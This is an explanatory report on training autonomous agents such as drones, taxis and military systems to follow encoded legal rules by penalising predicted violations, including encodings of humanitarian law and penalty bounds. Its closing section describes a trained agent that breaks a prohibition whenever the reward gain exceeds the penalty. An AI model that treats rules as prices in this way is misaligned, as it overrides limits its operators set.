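# Training autonomous agents to obey encoded rules by penalising predicted violations

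## What are the parts of an agent that combines written rules with learning?

An autonomous agent is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that chooses its own actions while carrying out a task. Engineers can specify its behaviour in advance or train it, but training favours whatever behaviour scores best, whether or not it is lawful. One remedy is to write a legal or operational rule in a form that a program can check, predict during training whether the agent is about to break the rule, and deduct points if so. Over many simulated attempts, the agent learns to avoid the actions that lose points.

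The method has no single inventor. The idea of a written rule inside an agent came from machine ethics, the study of how to build moral or legal standards into machines. Researchers who study norms in reinforcement learning (a norm is a statement of what an agent must or may not do) brought such rules into training. Much of the machinery for predicting and penalising trouble came from safe reinforcement learning, a field concerned with preventing accidents such as robot falls and car crashes. To a safety engineer, "violation" can mean that a robot has fallen over, while to a lawyer it means that somebody has failed in a duty. In this report, an encoded rule is a legal or operational rule written so that a program can decide whether an agent has broken it, and a violation is an action or outcome that breaks an encoded rule. A violation may or may not also be a breach of law, which means breaking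 the law itself.

One example is a simulated, unarmed survey drone that has to photograph a valley and earns more reward the sooner it finishes. The shortest route crosses a protected zone, such as the airspace over a hospital, which an encoded rule forbids the drone to enter. The time saved by crossing is worth 8 reward points, but each predicted crossing carries a 10-point penalty, so with these numbers the shortcut reduces the drone's total reward by 2 points. Both numbers are illustrative. In a real project, somebody would have to choose the size of the penalty, since no statute specifies it in reward points.

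### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the drone is the agent, and everything it deals with is its environment. A state describes the situation at one moment, including the drone's position, speed and remaining battery charge, and the wind. An action is something the drone can choose to do, such as turn or climb. The policy is the learned function the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes, and the reward is a number it receives after each action that measures progress on the task. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the cycle that most algorithms share, in which the agent observes the state, takes an action, then observes the next state and the reward. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error over many such cycles to obtain as much reward as possible over time.

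An agent's observations may not reveal the whole state of its environment. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a maze, where an image of a door might match many different places, each of which may call for a different action. Researchers call the problem a Markov decision process if the observations reveal the whole state, and a partially observable Markov decision process if they reveal only part of it. The difference matters for any rule about places, because a drone with a poor position fix can be inside the protected zone but outside it according to all the data available to its policy.

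"As much reward as possible over time" needs a definition, because rewards arrive one after another. The usual one is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also gives near rewards more weight than distant ones. In a worked example from *Reinforcement Learning*, with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the faster route has the higher return. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Because chance affects what happens, training aims to maximise the average return. The value of a state is the average return from that state under a given policy.

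Penalties further in the future shrink in the same way. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds of foresight. With that value, the penalty for a zone one minute's flight away would have almost no effect on the survey drone's choices.

### Whose rules the agent has to follow

The rules a designer might encode differ in who issues them and whom they bind. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. States make it through treaties and through practice that becomes customary law. According to *Geneva Conventions and the law*, a page by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), its core treaties are the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols, which protect civilians, medics and aid workers as well as wounded, shipwrecked and captured troops. Only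 states can join these treaties, but IHL also binds organised armed groups, according to the ICRC's *Who is bound by IHL* (2017). The ICRC's *Customary IHL* notes that this is unusual, because international law generally binds states. Customary rules apply whether or not a state has ratified a given treaty. The ICRC's *What is IHL* describes the rules as a balance between humanitarian concerns and military requirements. Such a balance is hard to encode in a program that has to answer yes or no.

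Rules of engagement are set at a lower level, by a military authority. They are binding directives on when, where and how its forces may use force or take other specified actions. Military legal advisers usually write them, according to Tobias Vestner's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024), and they appear in deployment orders, operational plans and standing directives. They combine political and military policy within the limits of international and domestic law, so they can forbid something that the law allows. They can also change from mission to mission. Vestner suggests that they could define a geographical zone in which operators may use an AI system, and a similar directive could bar the survey drone from the protected zone.

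Rules of engagement do not always stay within these limits. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, describes loosened rules of engagement that permit attacks across the border of a country with which the attacker is not formally at war. Such rules arguably break the law on when a state may resort to force, and a robot that followed them perfectly would carry out the breach. The report includes that law in the "laws of war", but it is separate from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct once fighting has begun.

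Traffic law and other ordinary regulations bind everyone who uses the roads of a territory. A national or local legislature, or an agency acting under its authority, issues them. Some translate easily into a test on a state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) lists a car on the wrong side of the road among the violations that an engineer can name in advance.

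Whichever body of rules the designer starts from, a claim that an agent "complies" can mean that it rarely breaks the encoded rules, that it never breaks them, or that its use is lawful. If the survey drone enters the zone on one simulated flight in a thousand, its violation rate is low, but it has still broken the encoded rule on that flight. If it never enters, it complies with the encoded rule, but its operators may still be breaking the law, because the map is out of date or because the law also protects a convoy of ambulances that no map shows.

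### The training loop

Training joins the reward, the rule and the policy in a cycle. For the drone it runs as follows.

1. The policy takes in the drone's state and proposes an action, for instance a turn towards the shortcut.
2. A dynamics model, which predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action, computes where the turn would put the drone. The program can feed that prediction back in, with a further action from the policy, and so extend the forecast. The number of future steps it covers is the prediction horizon.
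3. A rule checker, the program that applies the encoded rule, tests each predicted state: is this position inside the zone?
4. If it is, the training program subtracts the penalty of 10 points from the reward.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with high returns become more likely and actions with low returns less likely. The cycle then starts again.

Many reinforcement learning methods skip the second step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls these methods model-free, and they learn only from what happens when the agent acts. Thomas and colleagues object that such an agent must commit some violations before it can learn to avoid them, whereas an agent with a model can predict a violation before it occurs. This objection is much weaker in a simulator, where violations harm nobody, but it applies in full to an agent that keeps learning in the real world.

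Their own algorithm begins with data from random actions. In each round, it runs the current policy in the environment, stores what happened, and refits several dynamics models to all the data so far. It then runs the policy inside the models for ten steps at a time, starting from stored states and using a randomly chosen model for each prediction. It uses the mixture of recorded and imagined experience to update first its estimate of the return that each action will bring and then the policy. The environment in the experiments was itself a physics simulator, so there were two layers of simulation, one that engineers had written and one that the algorithm learned. The tests included no traffic rules, and the forbidden states were those in which a simulated robot had fallen over or, for a running "cheetah", touched the ground with its head.

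Their penalty also replaces the ordinary reward instead of being subtracted from it. Once the robot reaches a forbidden state, it receives a fixed negative reward at every step from then on, because the mathematical model has no way out of that state. This suits a fall, which ends the run, better than a zone crossing, because a drone can leave the zone, continue its survey and cross again. A penalty for each predicted crossing fits that case better.

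People write some of these parts and the algorithm learns the rest.

| Part | In the drone example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded rule and rule checker | The zone's boundary and the test for being inside it | People write them |
| Reward and penalty | Points for a quick survey; 10 points off per predicted crossing | People set them |
| Discount factor and prediction horizon | How much the future counts and how far the forecast runs | People choose them, often by trying several values |
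| Simulator | Wind, battery, flight | People write it |
| Dynamics model | Forecast of the next position | Usually learned from data |
| Estimate of returns | Expected points for each possible turn | Learned |
| Policy | Choice of the next turn | Learned |

This split is practical because the people who write the rules don't need to know in detail how the system moves. Thomas and colleagues ask the engineer to name only the forbidden states. Listing the irrecoverable states, which break no rule yet but lead to a violation whatever the agent does, would require that knowledge. Likewise, a lawyer or commander can say where the drone must not be without knowing how wide it turns in a crosswind.

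The test for violations can also be learned rather than written. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), the learned model has a second training objective, which is to detect violations. This may have improved its forecasts. In a qualitative comparison, it predicted ten frames ahead more accurately than the rival models, and the paper offers the extra objective as one possible reason. However, a learned detector is harder to check, because anyone can read and dispute a written test for being inside a boundary, but people find a learned detector's mistakes only when they see it make them.

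### Why designers combine the two

Writing every response by hand and leaving everything to learning both have many known failures. In 2008, Lin and colleagues organised them using a division they credit in part to the machine ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen.

In a top-down design, engineers start from a stated theory or code and turn it into an algorithm. This becomes difficult when rules conflict or the facts are unclear. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics rank human safety above obedience and obedience above self-preservation, but a robot following them still deadlocks when two people give it conflicting instructions. A robot with a rule against letting people come to harm would need to know that a surgeon holding a blade over a wounded soldier is there to help. Military officers know that rules of engagement cannot cover every situation, and they leave much to the soldier's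 judgement.

A bottom-up design puts the agent in an environment where it tries courses of action and earns reward for the good ones. This design works best with a single clear goal. It is less likely to produce a clear choice when there are several goals or the information is confusing, and in a new situation the agent has no rule to fall back on. Learned patterns also come without an explanation of why the agent chose as it did.

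Lin and colleagues therefore prefer a hybrid that combines some written rules with machine learning, much as people build on inborn tendencies through upbringing and experience. For military robots, they would program in the laws of war and the rules of engagement as a substitute for a full morality. They argue that each approach can offset the other's weaknesses, but no experiment supports this, and they expected machine learning to remain rudimentary for the immediate future. A hybrid can also keep the faults of both parts, since the same agent can have a badly drafted rule and a policy that copes poorly with new situations.

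*Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023), a preprint without peer review, describes a small simulation of a hybrid robot that follows an elderly resident around the home but must stay out of any room when told to. The robot has a rule checker and a set of example cases validated by an experienced care practitioner. It can override a rule when similar cases and its own priority settings both support doing so. When the resident failed to come out of the bathroom, a robot that only followed the rules stayed outside, while the hybrid went to check after roughly 15 minutes. In another run the resident was merely slow, and the hybrid intruded unnecessarily. This design lets acquired knowledge override a written rule, which legal prohibitions seldom allow.

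In penalised training, the written rule shapes what the agent learns. This method is hard to place in the old division because it looks like a hybrid but can also count as bottom-up. Lin and colleagues allow a bottom-up design to use a prior theory if the theory only specifies the task and leaves the control structure alone, and a penalty meets that condition because it changes the score. After training, the designer can remove the rule checker, leaving a policy that contains no explicit rule, only tendencies that the rule helped to form. The written rule stays in the running agent only if the designer keeps a component to apply it. One example is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which checks a proposed use of force against written constraints before the robot can carry it out.

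## How are rules of engagement and legal duties written so that a program can check them?

A program can check a legal rule only after someone has translated it into conditions on data. For "Do not stop on the road", the encoding must define "stop" and "road", and specify whether taxis are exempt and whether the exemption still applies when there is an almost empty car park forty metres away. Logicians and lawyers worked on such questions long before autonomous agents existed, and most encodings use their tools.

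### Duties, permissions and exceptions

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what an agent ought to do, may do and must not do. It writes O(p) for an obligation to bring about p, F(p) for a prohibition and P(p) for a permission. Each can be defined from the others:

F(p) = O(not p)

P(p) = not O(not p)

A prohibition on p is an obligation to avoid p, and a permission for p means there is no obligation to avoid it. A vertical bar adds a condition, so F(stop | on road) means "when on the road, do not stop".

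*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, also uses constitutive rules. These rules state that one thing counts as another in a given context, but impose no duty. For example, taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing, unless the person taking it manages the shop. A checker needs such rules because sensors record speeds and positions, while laws refer to theft, parking and intrusion.

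Exceptions are harder to encode. Suppose there is a duty to do p and a permission not to do p in situation q. One reading is that the duty persists in q, so not doing p is still a violation. Another, which Alcaraz adopts, is that q suspends the duty. If the duty to stop at red lights persists during emergencies, an autonomous ambulance in training loses points every time it crosses one on an emergency call, and its policy may learn to wait. Suspending the duty during emergencies removes that penalty.

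Exceptions are awkward to write in classical logic because new information never removes a conclusion. In defeasible logic, it can. Strict rules hold whenever their conditions do, defeasible rules hold only "normally", and priority statements settle which rule prevails in a conflict. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) uses a rule language with these features and illustrates it with a self-driving car. One defeasible rule permits the car to cross an intersection on a green light, and another prohibits exceeding the speed limit by more than 5 mph where the limit is under 55. A priority statement puts the speed rule first, so a green light doesn't permit the car to cross at 70 mph. The rule against entering a street marked "Do not enter" is strict and overrides any defeasible rule that conflicts with it.

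If the drafter forgets a priority statement, the program can reach two sets of conclusions, each internally consistent, with one permitting an action and the other prohibiting it. Tummala and Inclezan regard this as a sign of bad drafting and assume it doesn't happen. Their language also has a third category for actions that no rule mentions, whereas the definitions above permit every action unless there is an obligation to avoid it. A commander who wants soldiers or machines to ask a superior before taking an action that no rule mentions would need that third category. Theorem provers can work out which rules prevail, and the computer scientist Emery Neufeld has used one during training.

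### A taxi stops on the road

Alcaraz's worked example starts with an autonomous taxi standing still on a city street at 16:23. A customer has asked it to stop, and an almost empty car park is nearby. The example has two prohibitions, F(speeding) and F(stop | on road). The program turns the raw state into facts, then uses them to build arguments for or against applying each prohibition.

| Raw state | Fact | Argument |
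|---|---|---|
| Terrain: road | On the road | The ban on stopping applies |
| Vehicle type: taxi | Is a taxi | Taxis may stop on the road |
| Camera image, GPS position | Car park within 40 m, at least 10 free spaces | The taxi could park instead |
| Few cars nearby | No traffic | Speeding is acceptable here |
| Area: urban | In a city | Cities allow no exceptions to the speed limit |

A programmer can write most of these translations as simple tests, but images need a learned classifier or a language model, so even this explicit system may rely on components that nobody can read. The simple tests can also be wrong. A sample line of code in the thesis classifies the car as speeding if its speed is greater than or equal to the limit, yet a later example treats driving at 50 km/h in a 50 km/h zone as compliant. The line is only an illustration, but in a real system it would penalise driving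 at exactly the limit and train the policy to drive more slowly than the law requires.

The arguments come from two "avatars", stored models of the views of the taxi company and of law enforcement. An argument stands if no other argument attacks it, or if arguments that stand defeat all its attackers. For speeding, the company's avatar supplies the argument that there is no traffic, and law enforcement's supplies the counterargument that cities allow no exceptions. For stopping, the argument is that the vehicle is a taxi, and the counterargument is that there is parking nearby. Both prohibitions stand. Because the taxi is stationary, it complies with the ban on speeding but violates the ban on stopping, so the judge, the thesis's name for its rule checker, returns 0 for speeding and −1 for stopping. The agent learns from this signal separately from the reward for its task.

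The judge checks only the state the taxi has reached. A checker of this kind could also check a predicted state, as in the drone's training loop.

Because every step is explicit, an investigator could reconstruct why the taxi lost a point. But the design lets a company help decide when a traffic rule applies to its own vehicles, which legislatures are unlikely to accept without further safeguards. If two arguments attack each other and a ranking of the stakeholders doesn't settle the matter, the judge may also treat the prohibition as out of force and report no violation. Someone encoding the protection of civilians would probably want the prohibition to stay in force by default.

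### Duties that unfold over time

Many duties concern the order of events, which a single state doesn't show. Temporal logic has operators for expressing this order. "Always p" means that p holds at every moment from now on, "eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later moment, and "p until q" means that q eventually holds and p holds at every moment until then. A checker evaluates these formulas on a recorded or predicted sequence of states.

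The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, which states agreed in 1972, are full of such duties, and researchers have trained ship-steering agents on encoded versions of them. When two power-driven vessels cross with a risk of collision, the vessel that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way. The other is the stand-on vessel, which must keep its course and speed. A naive encoding of the duty to give way would be:

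always (if a vessel is crossing from starboard with a risk of collision, then eventually turn or slow down)

A ship that turned an hour too late would satisfy this formula. The "eventually" therefore needs a deadline, such as 60 seconds. The regulations give no number and require only "early and substantial action", so somebody has to decide how early and how substantial the action must be.

"Until" fits the stand-on vessel's duty to hold its course and speed until the risk has passed or it becomes apparent that the other vessel isn't giving way. It also fits the overtaking vessel's duty to keep clear until it is finally past. Under the regulations, a later change in the bearing between the two ships doesn't turn the overtaking vessel into a crossing vessel. A checker that looked only at current positions could classify the end of an overtaking manoeuvre as a crossing and assign the duty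 to the wrong ship. The checker and the policy both need a record of how the encounter began, since the policy can't follow a rule that depends on something it doesn't observe.

Some of the regulations also take priority over others. The overtaking rule overrides the crossing rule, and a general clause allows a ship to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. A programmer can encode this as a priority order, with immediate danger first, then overtaking, then crossing.

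The rules for crossing and overtaking describe two vessels at a time. A ship may meet one vessel crossing from starboard and another from port, with a risk of collision with both. It must turn or slow down for the vessel to starboard but keep its course and speed for the vessel to port, and it can't do both. Ranking the rules by type of encounter doesn't help, because both encounters are crossings. Human crews fall back on good seamanship, which the regulations expect of them anyway. A programmer can add a tie-break, such as dealing with the nearer vessel first, but that rule isn't in the treaty, so whether a ship that followed it had complied with the law would depend on the circumstances.

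### Grading violations by severity

When an agent can't obey every rule, its designer may want it to break the least serious one. Tummala and Inclezan provide for this with answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of conclusions that satisfy all the program's rules. Their agent searches for plans and compares the penalty points that each would incur. It doesn't learn by trial and error, and the penalties don't reduce a reward during training.

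Their scale gives each violation 1 to 3 penalty points. Rolling through a stop sign gets 2, entering a closed street or failing to stop for pedestrians gets 3, and speeding gets 1 to 3, depending on the excess. A car might have three plans for the same trip. In the first, it drives through a crossing while people are walking over it, and perhaps also runs a red light. In the second, it takes a closed street and then drives at 65 mph where the limit is 45. In the third, it takes the closed street but keeps to 45. An earlier framework by Harders and Inclezan had a "risky" mode for emergencies that ranked plans only by their number of steps, so it ranked all three equally. On the new scale, the second plan gets 6 points and the third gets 3.

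The plan that endangers pedestrians also gets a penalty of 3 if the light is green and the car keeps to the speed limit. So the basic scale gives the same penalty to driving at people as to driving down an empty closed street. Tummala and Inclezan present the numbers as an illustration, then refine the penalties for pedestrians and school buses, and say that experts in ethics and traffic regulation should set the real values.

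Adding points together also means that two stop-sign violations are penalised more than one pedestrian-crossing violation, a ranking of harms that few people would accept. Alcaraz mentions an alternative: keep a separate signal for each rule and rank the rules, so that no number of minor violations can outweigh a major one. Either way, the designer has to compare violations in a way that the law usually doesn't.

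### The tests that an attack has to pass

The rule against entering a closed street is a bright-line rule, because two competent people with the same map and the car's position will agree on whether the car has entered it. The drone's protected zone works in the same way. International humanitarian law contains some bright lines, but it also relies on standards, which call for judgement. The best known is proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", and no sensor can measure whether harm is excessive.

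The most explicit attempt to put international humanitarian law into a program is a framework by a lawyer and two computer scientists. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) sets out its legal basis, and *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) develops the formulas. The legal tests are drawn from the targeting cycle, the steps commanders follow when planning an attack, from setting goals to assessing results.

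| Legal test | Question | How the framework encodes it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is the target a lawful one? | A filter removes unlawful targets |
| Article 57(3) | Does another target offer a similar advantage with less danger to civilians? | Compares harm between targets of equal advantage |
| Proportionality | Is the expected harm to civilians excessive? | Harm divided by advantage must not exceed a threshold, p |
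| Minimisation | Could another option do less harm? | Selects the lowest ratio of harm to advantage |
| Weapons law | Does a treaty forbid this weapon or this use of it? | Compares the weapon's details with a list |

An option must pass all these tests and meet the commander's goals. If none does, the system determines that no lawful attack would achieve those goals.

In this framework, learned components may recognise objects, predict the results of each option and score those results for military advantage and civilian harm. The scores could come from a model trained on outcomes that people have rated numerically. The legal tests are explicit formulas, because somebody may later have to justify the decision. A commander can delegate some tests and keep others, but remains legally responsible either way.

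The formulas themselves need checking. The treaty refers to targets with a "similar" military advantage. The 2022 version uses an approximate equality, but the 2023 version requires the two scores to be equal, so a target scoring 7.00 would not be compared with one scoring 7.01. The proportionality formula has a more serious problem. The 2023 version replaces harm with a score for civilian well-being, which falls as harm rises, and passes an option if its advantage is no greater than p times that score. This seems backwards, because with p at 1 and a well-being score of 5, an attack with an advantage of 4 passes, while one that does the same harm for an advantage of 6 fails. In the 2022 version, a greater advantage makes the test easier to pass, which is consistent with the law. Kwik and colleagues say that the tests need formal and legal verification, which should catch such errors.

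The minimisation test rests on a debatable reading of the duty, because it compares options by their ratio of harm to advantage rather than by harm alone. It selects an option with a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10 (a ratio of 0.2) over one with a harm of 1 and an advantage of 4 (a ratio of 0.25), although the first does twice the harm. Kwik and colleagues can defend this up to a point, since the duty extends only to what is feasible and commanders may consider how much advantage they would lose by taking a precaution.

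Even with perfect formulas, most of the legal judgement would go into setting their inputs. The framework assumes that the filter for distinction works. The law supplies no value for p, and Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that equally reasonable commanders can disagree about the same attack. They note that everyone prefers five civilian deaths to ten, but that it is much less clear how to compare a museum full of art with a hotel full of guests. They see scoring harm and advantage as the main technical and moral difficulty, and this is the part they would allow a machine to learn. The framework is a design for discussion that identifies where judgements are needed, but it does not show that a machine can make them.

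### What a perfect score on proportionality shows

Two papers from 2026 train agents to judge proportionality. One, Maathuis's *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, describes each attack by four features. Civilian injuries, civilian deaths and military advantage are each low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is present or absent. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 states. The agent sees one state and answers "proportional" or "disproportional". It receives 10 points if the answer matches an "expert rule" and loses 10 if it doesn't. A second version counts psychological harm among the injuries.

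Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the return for each action in each state, reached 100% accuracy in both versions. The results list 34 proportional and 20 disproportional cases in the first version, and 32 and 22 in the second. Both pairs add up to 54, the number of states on which the agent trained. The perfect score therefore shows that the agent can reproduce a table it has already seen, but does not test it on cases outside that table. Somebody also had to supply the right answer for all 54 states before training could begin, so a program could have looked the answers up.

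Reinforcement learning also adds little to this task, because the training program draws each state at random. The agent's answer has no effect on what happens next, so there are no consequences to predict. The agent labels attacks and never has to choose a course of action under a legal limit.

Maathuis's companion paper, *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, trains two other algorithms on the same 54 states. PPO, which improves a policy in small, limited steps, again scored 100%, though Maathuis concedes that it may have overfitted. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, scored about 44% and 41%, while answering "proportional" every time would have scored 63% and 59%. An agent that is right 44% of the time should lose 1.2 points per answer on average, yet SARSA's reward in training settled at about +48 per episode, close to that of the agents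 with perfect scores. This inconsistency may come from a fault in the program or the evaluation.

Neither paper identifies the experts behind the rule, and the data are based on earlier work on cyber operations by Maathuis and two colleagues. The scores therefore measure agreement with an encoded rule of unknown legal standing. Somebody also does the hardest part of the legal assessment before the agent starts, by deciding that the expected deaths are "medium" and the advantage "high".

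### Which rules to encode

Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, an essay on lethal autonomous weapon systems, argues that people underestimate how hard it is to follow the law because they do it without noticing how. One difficulty he describes is that laws vary widely. Some are as concrete as a computer command and others as abstract as a moral principle, and they may permit, require or forbid. Laws also depend on words whose meaning is hard to fix. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I, for example, requires "all reasonable precautions" to protect civilians in operations at sea or in the air, and what it demands depends almost entirely on the meaning of "reasonable".

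The remaining difficulty, which he calls global reasoning, is that rules seldom apply alone. The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibit killing an enemy "treacherously". States came to read this as a ban on assassination, a meaning nobody could work out from the sentence itself. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the proper emblem, while rules of engagement in counter-insurgency have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, even some that seemed to be doing medical work. Reconciling the two requires knowing why each rule exists and how fighters have used unmarked vehicles.

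Schieman considers the objection that a machine need only act in accordance with the law, whether or not it follows any rule. He is partly sympathetic, but replies that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would at best learn something close to the law. It might learn to avoid targeting civilians other things being equal, whereas the law forbids targeting them at all. This criticism applies only partly to penalised training, because the rule checker can contain the absolute prohibition. It still applies to the trained policy, which learns only tendencies.

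The best reply to Schieman is to encode only the narrow rules and leave the standards to people. The framework for humanitarian law allows for this, since a commander can keep the proportionality test and delegate something simpler. Kwik and colleagues also point out that proportionality and minimisation don't apply where an attack can't harm civilians. For example, a weapon that is bad at telling military from civilian objects might still be lawful if its designers intend it only for use underwater. People can therefore make the judgement in advance and give the machine the result as a boundary and a time limit, which a program can check.

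This removes the abstract rules and most of the vague words from the machine's task. It handles global reasoning less well, because the facts behind the commander's judgement can change after the machine sets out. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't lawful or that the harm would be excessive. A machine that checks only its position and the time would not detect civilians entering the area. Somebody therefore has to keep watching, or the permission has to expire before the facts are likely to change.

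## How large must a penalty be to deter a violation?

Once a program can recognise a violation, its designer has to decide how many points to deduct for it. If the penalty is too small, the agent still scores higher by breaking the rule. If it is far too large, training may take much longer or produce an agent that avoids violations by doing nothing. The arithmetic is simplest when the agent knows exactly what each action will do, so we will assume this for now. In practice, most agents that predict outcomes have to learn a dynamics model, which can be wrong.

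### When it is already too late to comply

Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that is so close to a pedestrian, and moving so fast, that it will hit them even if it brakes immediately. A rule checker that tests only for collisions would find nothing wrong, because the car has not hit anyone yet.

To deal with such cases, they sort states into three kinds. A violating state breaks the encoded rule. An irrecoverable state breaks no rule yet, but every sequence of actions from it leads to a violating state. Every other state is safe, meaning that at least one course of action from it avoids violations for ever. An action is safe if it leads to a safe state and unsafe otherwise.

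Whether a state is irrecoverable depends on the machine as well as the rule. Suppose the survey drone is flying straight at the protected zone at 20 metres per second and can brake but not turn. If braking slows it by 4 metres per second each second, it needs 50 metres to stop, so every position closer than that is irrecoverable at that speed. A heavier camera that halves the braking doubles the stopping distance to 100 metres.

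### Deriving the bound

Thomas and colleagues calculate how large the penalty must be for every unsafe action to have a lower return than every safe one. In their setting, the agent earns between r_min and r_max points at each step until it commits a violation. From then on, it loses C points at every step. They also assume that an unsafe action leads to a violation after at most H* steps, whatever the agent does next.

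A reward of r at every step for ever has a return of r/(1 − γ), and a fraction γ^H* of that sum comes from the steps after the first H*. The best that can follow an unsafe action is therefore r_max for H* steps and −C after that:

[r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*] / (1 − γ)

On a safe course, the worst that can happen is that the agent earns r_min for ever:

r_min / (1 − γ)

The penalty is large enough if the unsafe return is below the safe one. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) and solving for C gives the bound:

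C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

The table applies it to rewards between 0 and 1 with γ at 0.99. The last column converts the endless series of penalties into a single penalty at the moment of the violation, which is C/(1 − γ), or 100 times C.

| Delay H* (steps) | Most the agent can earn before the violation | Weight of a charge after that delay | C must exceed | Equivalent single charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
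| 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.90 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 0.37 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 0.0066 | 151 | 15,100 |

Delay raises the penalty needed to deter a violation, because it gives the agent longer to collect rewards and because discounting shrinks the penalty. At a delay of 100 steps, the agent can first collect rewards worth 63.4 points, and discounting multiplies the penalty by 0.366, so the penalty must exceed 63.4 divided by 0.366, or about 173. The rewards level off at 100 points as the delay grows, but discounting keeps shrinking the penalty, so for long delays the required penalty grows exponentially.

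The paper defines H* as the number of steps counted from the irrecoverable state, but the count in its proof starts one step earlier, at the action that leads to that state. Under the paper's definition, the exponent should be H* + 1, which raises C from 0.106 to 0.117 for ten steps and from 1.73 to 1.76 for 100.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) found the same exponential growth for a single penalty that ends the run. One of their examples is a robot on a shelf that loses a point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains a point per unit of time while it falls off. With the settings in their plots, their formula gives a minimum penalty of 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, 39 if it lasts three and 295 if it lasts five.

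They advise penalising the earliest state in a chain that ends in failure. For the drone, that would mean penalising it for coming within stopping distance of the zone instead of for entering it. A much smaller penalty would then be enough, but someone would have to know the stopping distance, and too wide a margin would penalise lawful flying.

### What the proof takes for granted

Much of the deterrent in this calculation comes from the assumption that a violation ends all further gain. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the agent's future is worth up to 100 points, which it forfeits if it commits a violation. If a safe course worth at least half a point per step were always available, the bound for a ten-step delay would be −0.45, so no penalty would be needed.

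The same assumption can also increase the penalty required. Suppose the rewards run from −1 to 0 because the drone loses points for every moment in the air. The gap between the best and worst reward is still 1, but C must now exceed 1.106, equivalent to a one-time penalty of about 111 instead of 10.6. A violation that ends the mission also stops the losses, so the penalty must outweigh the benefit of stopping them.

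The proof also doesn't cover states in which every action is unsafe. A ship is in such a state if it must turn for one vessel and hold its course for another, and so is the car that can no longer avoid the pedestrian. If the penalty for a collision is the same at 10 km/h as at 60 km/h, braking before the impact can improve the car's score only by delaying the penalty.

The bound has a deeper problem when actions have random effects. Thomas and colleagues sketch a version for this case in an appendix, where an action counts as irrecoverable if the probability of an eventual violation is at least p whatever the agent does next. They assume that such an action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q, and note that q can't exceed p. But their formula for the penalty divides by qγ^H − p, which is then negative. For rewards between 0 and 1, no penalty satisfies the condition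 they set out to meet.

A better formula for the penalty would not solve this. If p is 5%, the penalty has to make actions with a risk just above 5% less attractive than actions with a risk just below it. However large the penalty, the two risks can be so close that a difference in reward outweighs the difference in expected penalty.

The bound also applies to the policy with the highest possible return, and training only approximates that policy. Many algorithms, including the one that Thomas and colleagues build on, add a bonus for randomness so that the agent keeps trying different actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that with this bonus no finite penalty reduces the probability of an unsafe action to zero, because the best policy gives every action some probability. A large enough penalty makes the probability as small as the designer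 likes, and above a finite threshold the most probable action is always safe. An operator can therefore remove the randomness after training by having the agent always take its most probable action.

One experiment used a simulated pendulum that was rewarded for leaning towards 40 degrees and penalised 90 points if it passed 90 degrees. Its motor was too weak to hold it at 40 degrees, so it could not recover once it reached the target. The trained agents leaned towards the target but stopped short of the angle from which they could not recover, so a penalty that applied only beyond 90 degrees was enough to teach them where that angle was.

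### When a penalty becomes a price

A drone that crosses the protected zone can carry on with its survey, so its penalty is a one-off deduction that it can make up. A 10-point penalty outweighs the shortcut's usual gain of 8 points, but when a headwind slows the detour, the gain might be 12. Crossing would then leave the drone 2 points ahead, so the policy with the highest return would be to cross.

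The training has worked correctly, since it found the best policy for the score. The agent breaks the rule whenever the trip is worth more than the penalty. A legal prohibition is different, because a hospital keeps its protection even in a headwind. Tests on calm days would show no violations, so they would not reveal the problem.

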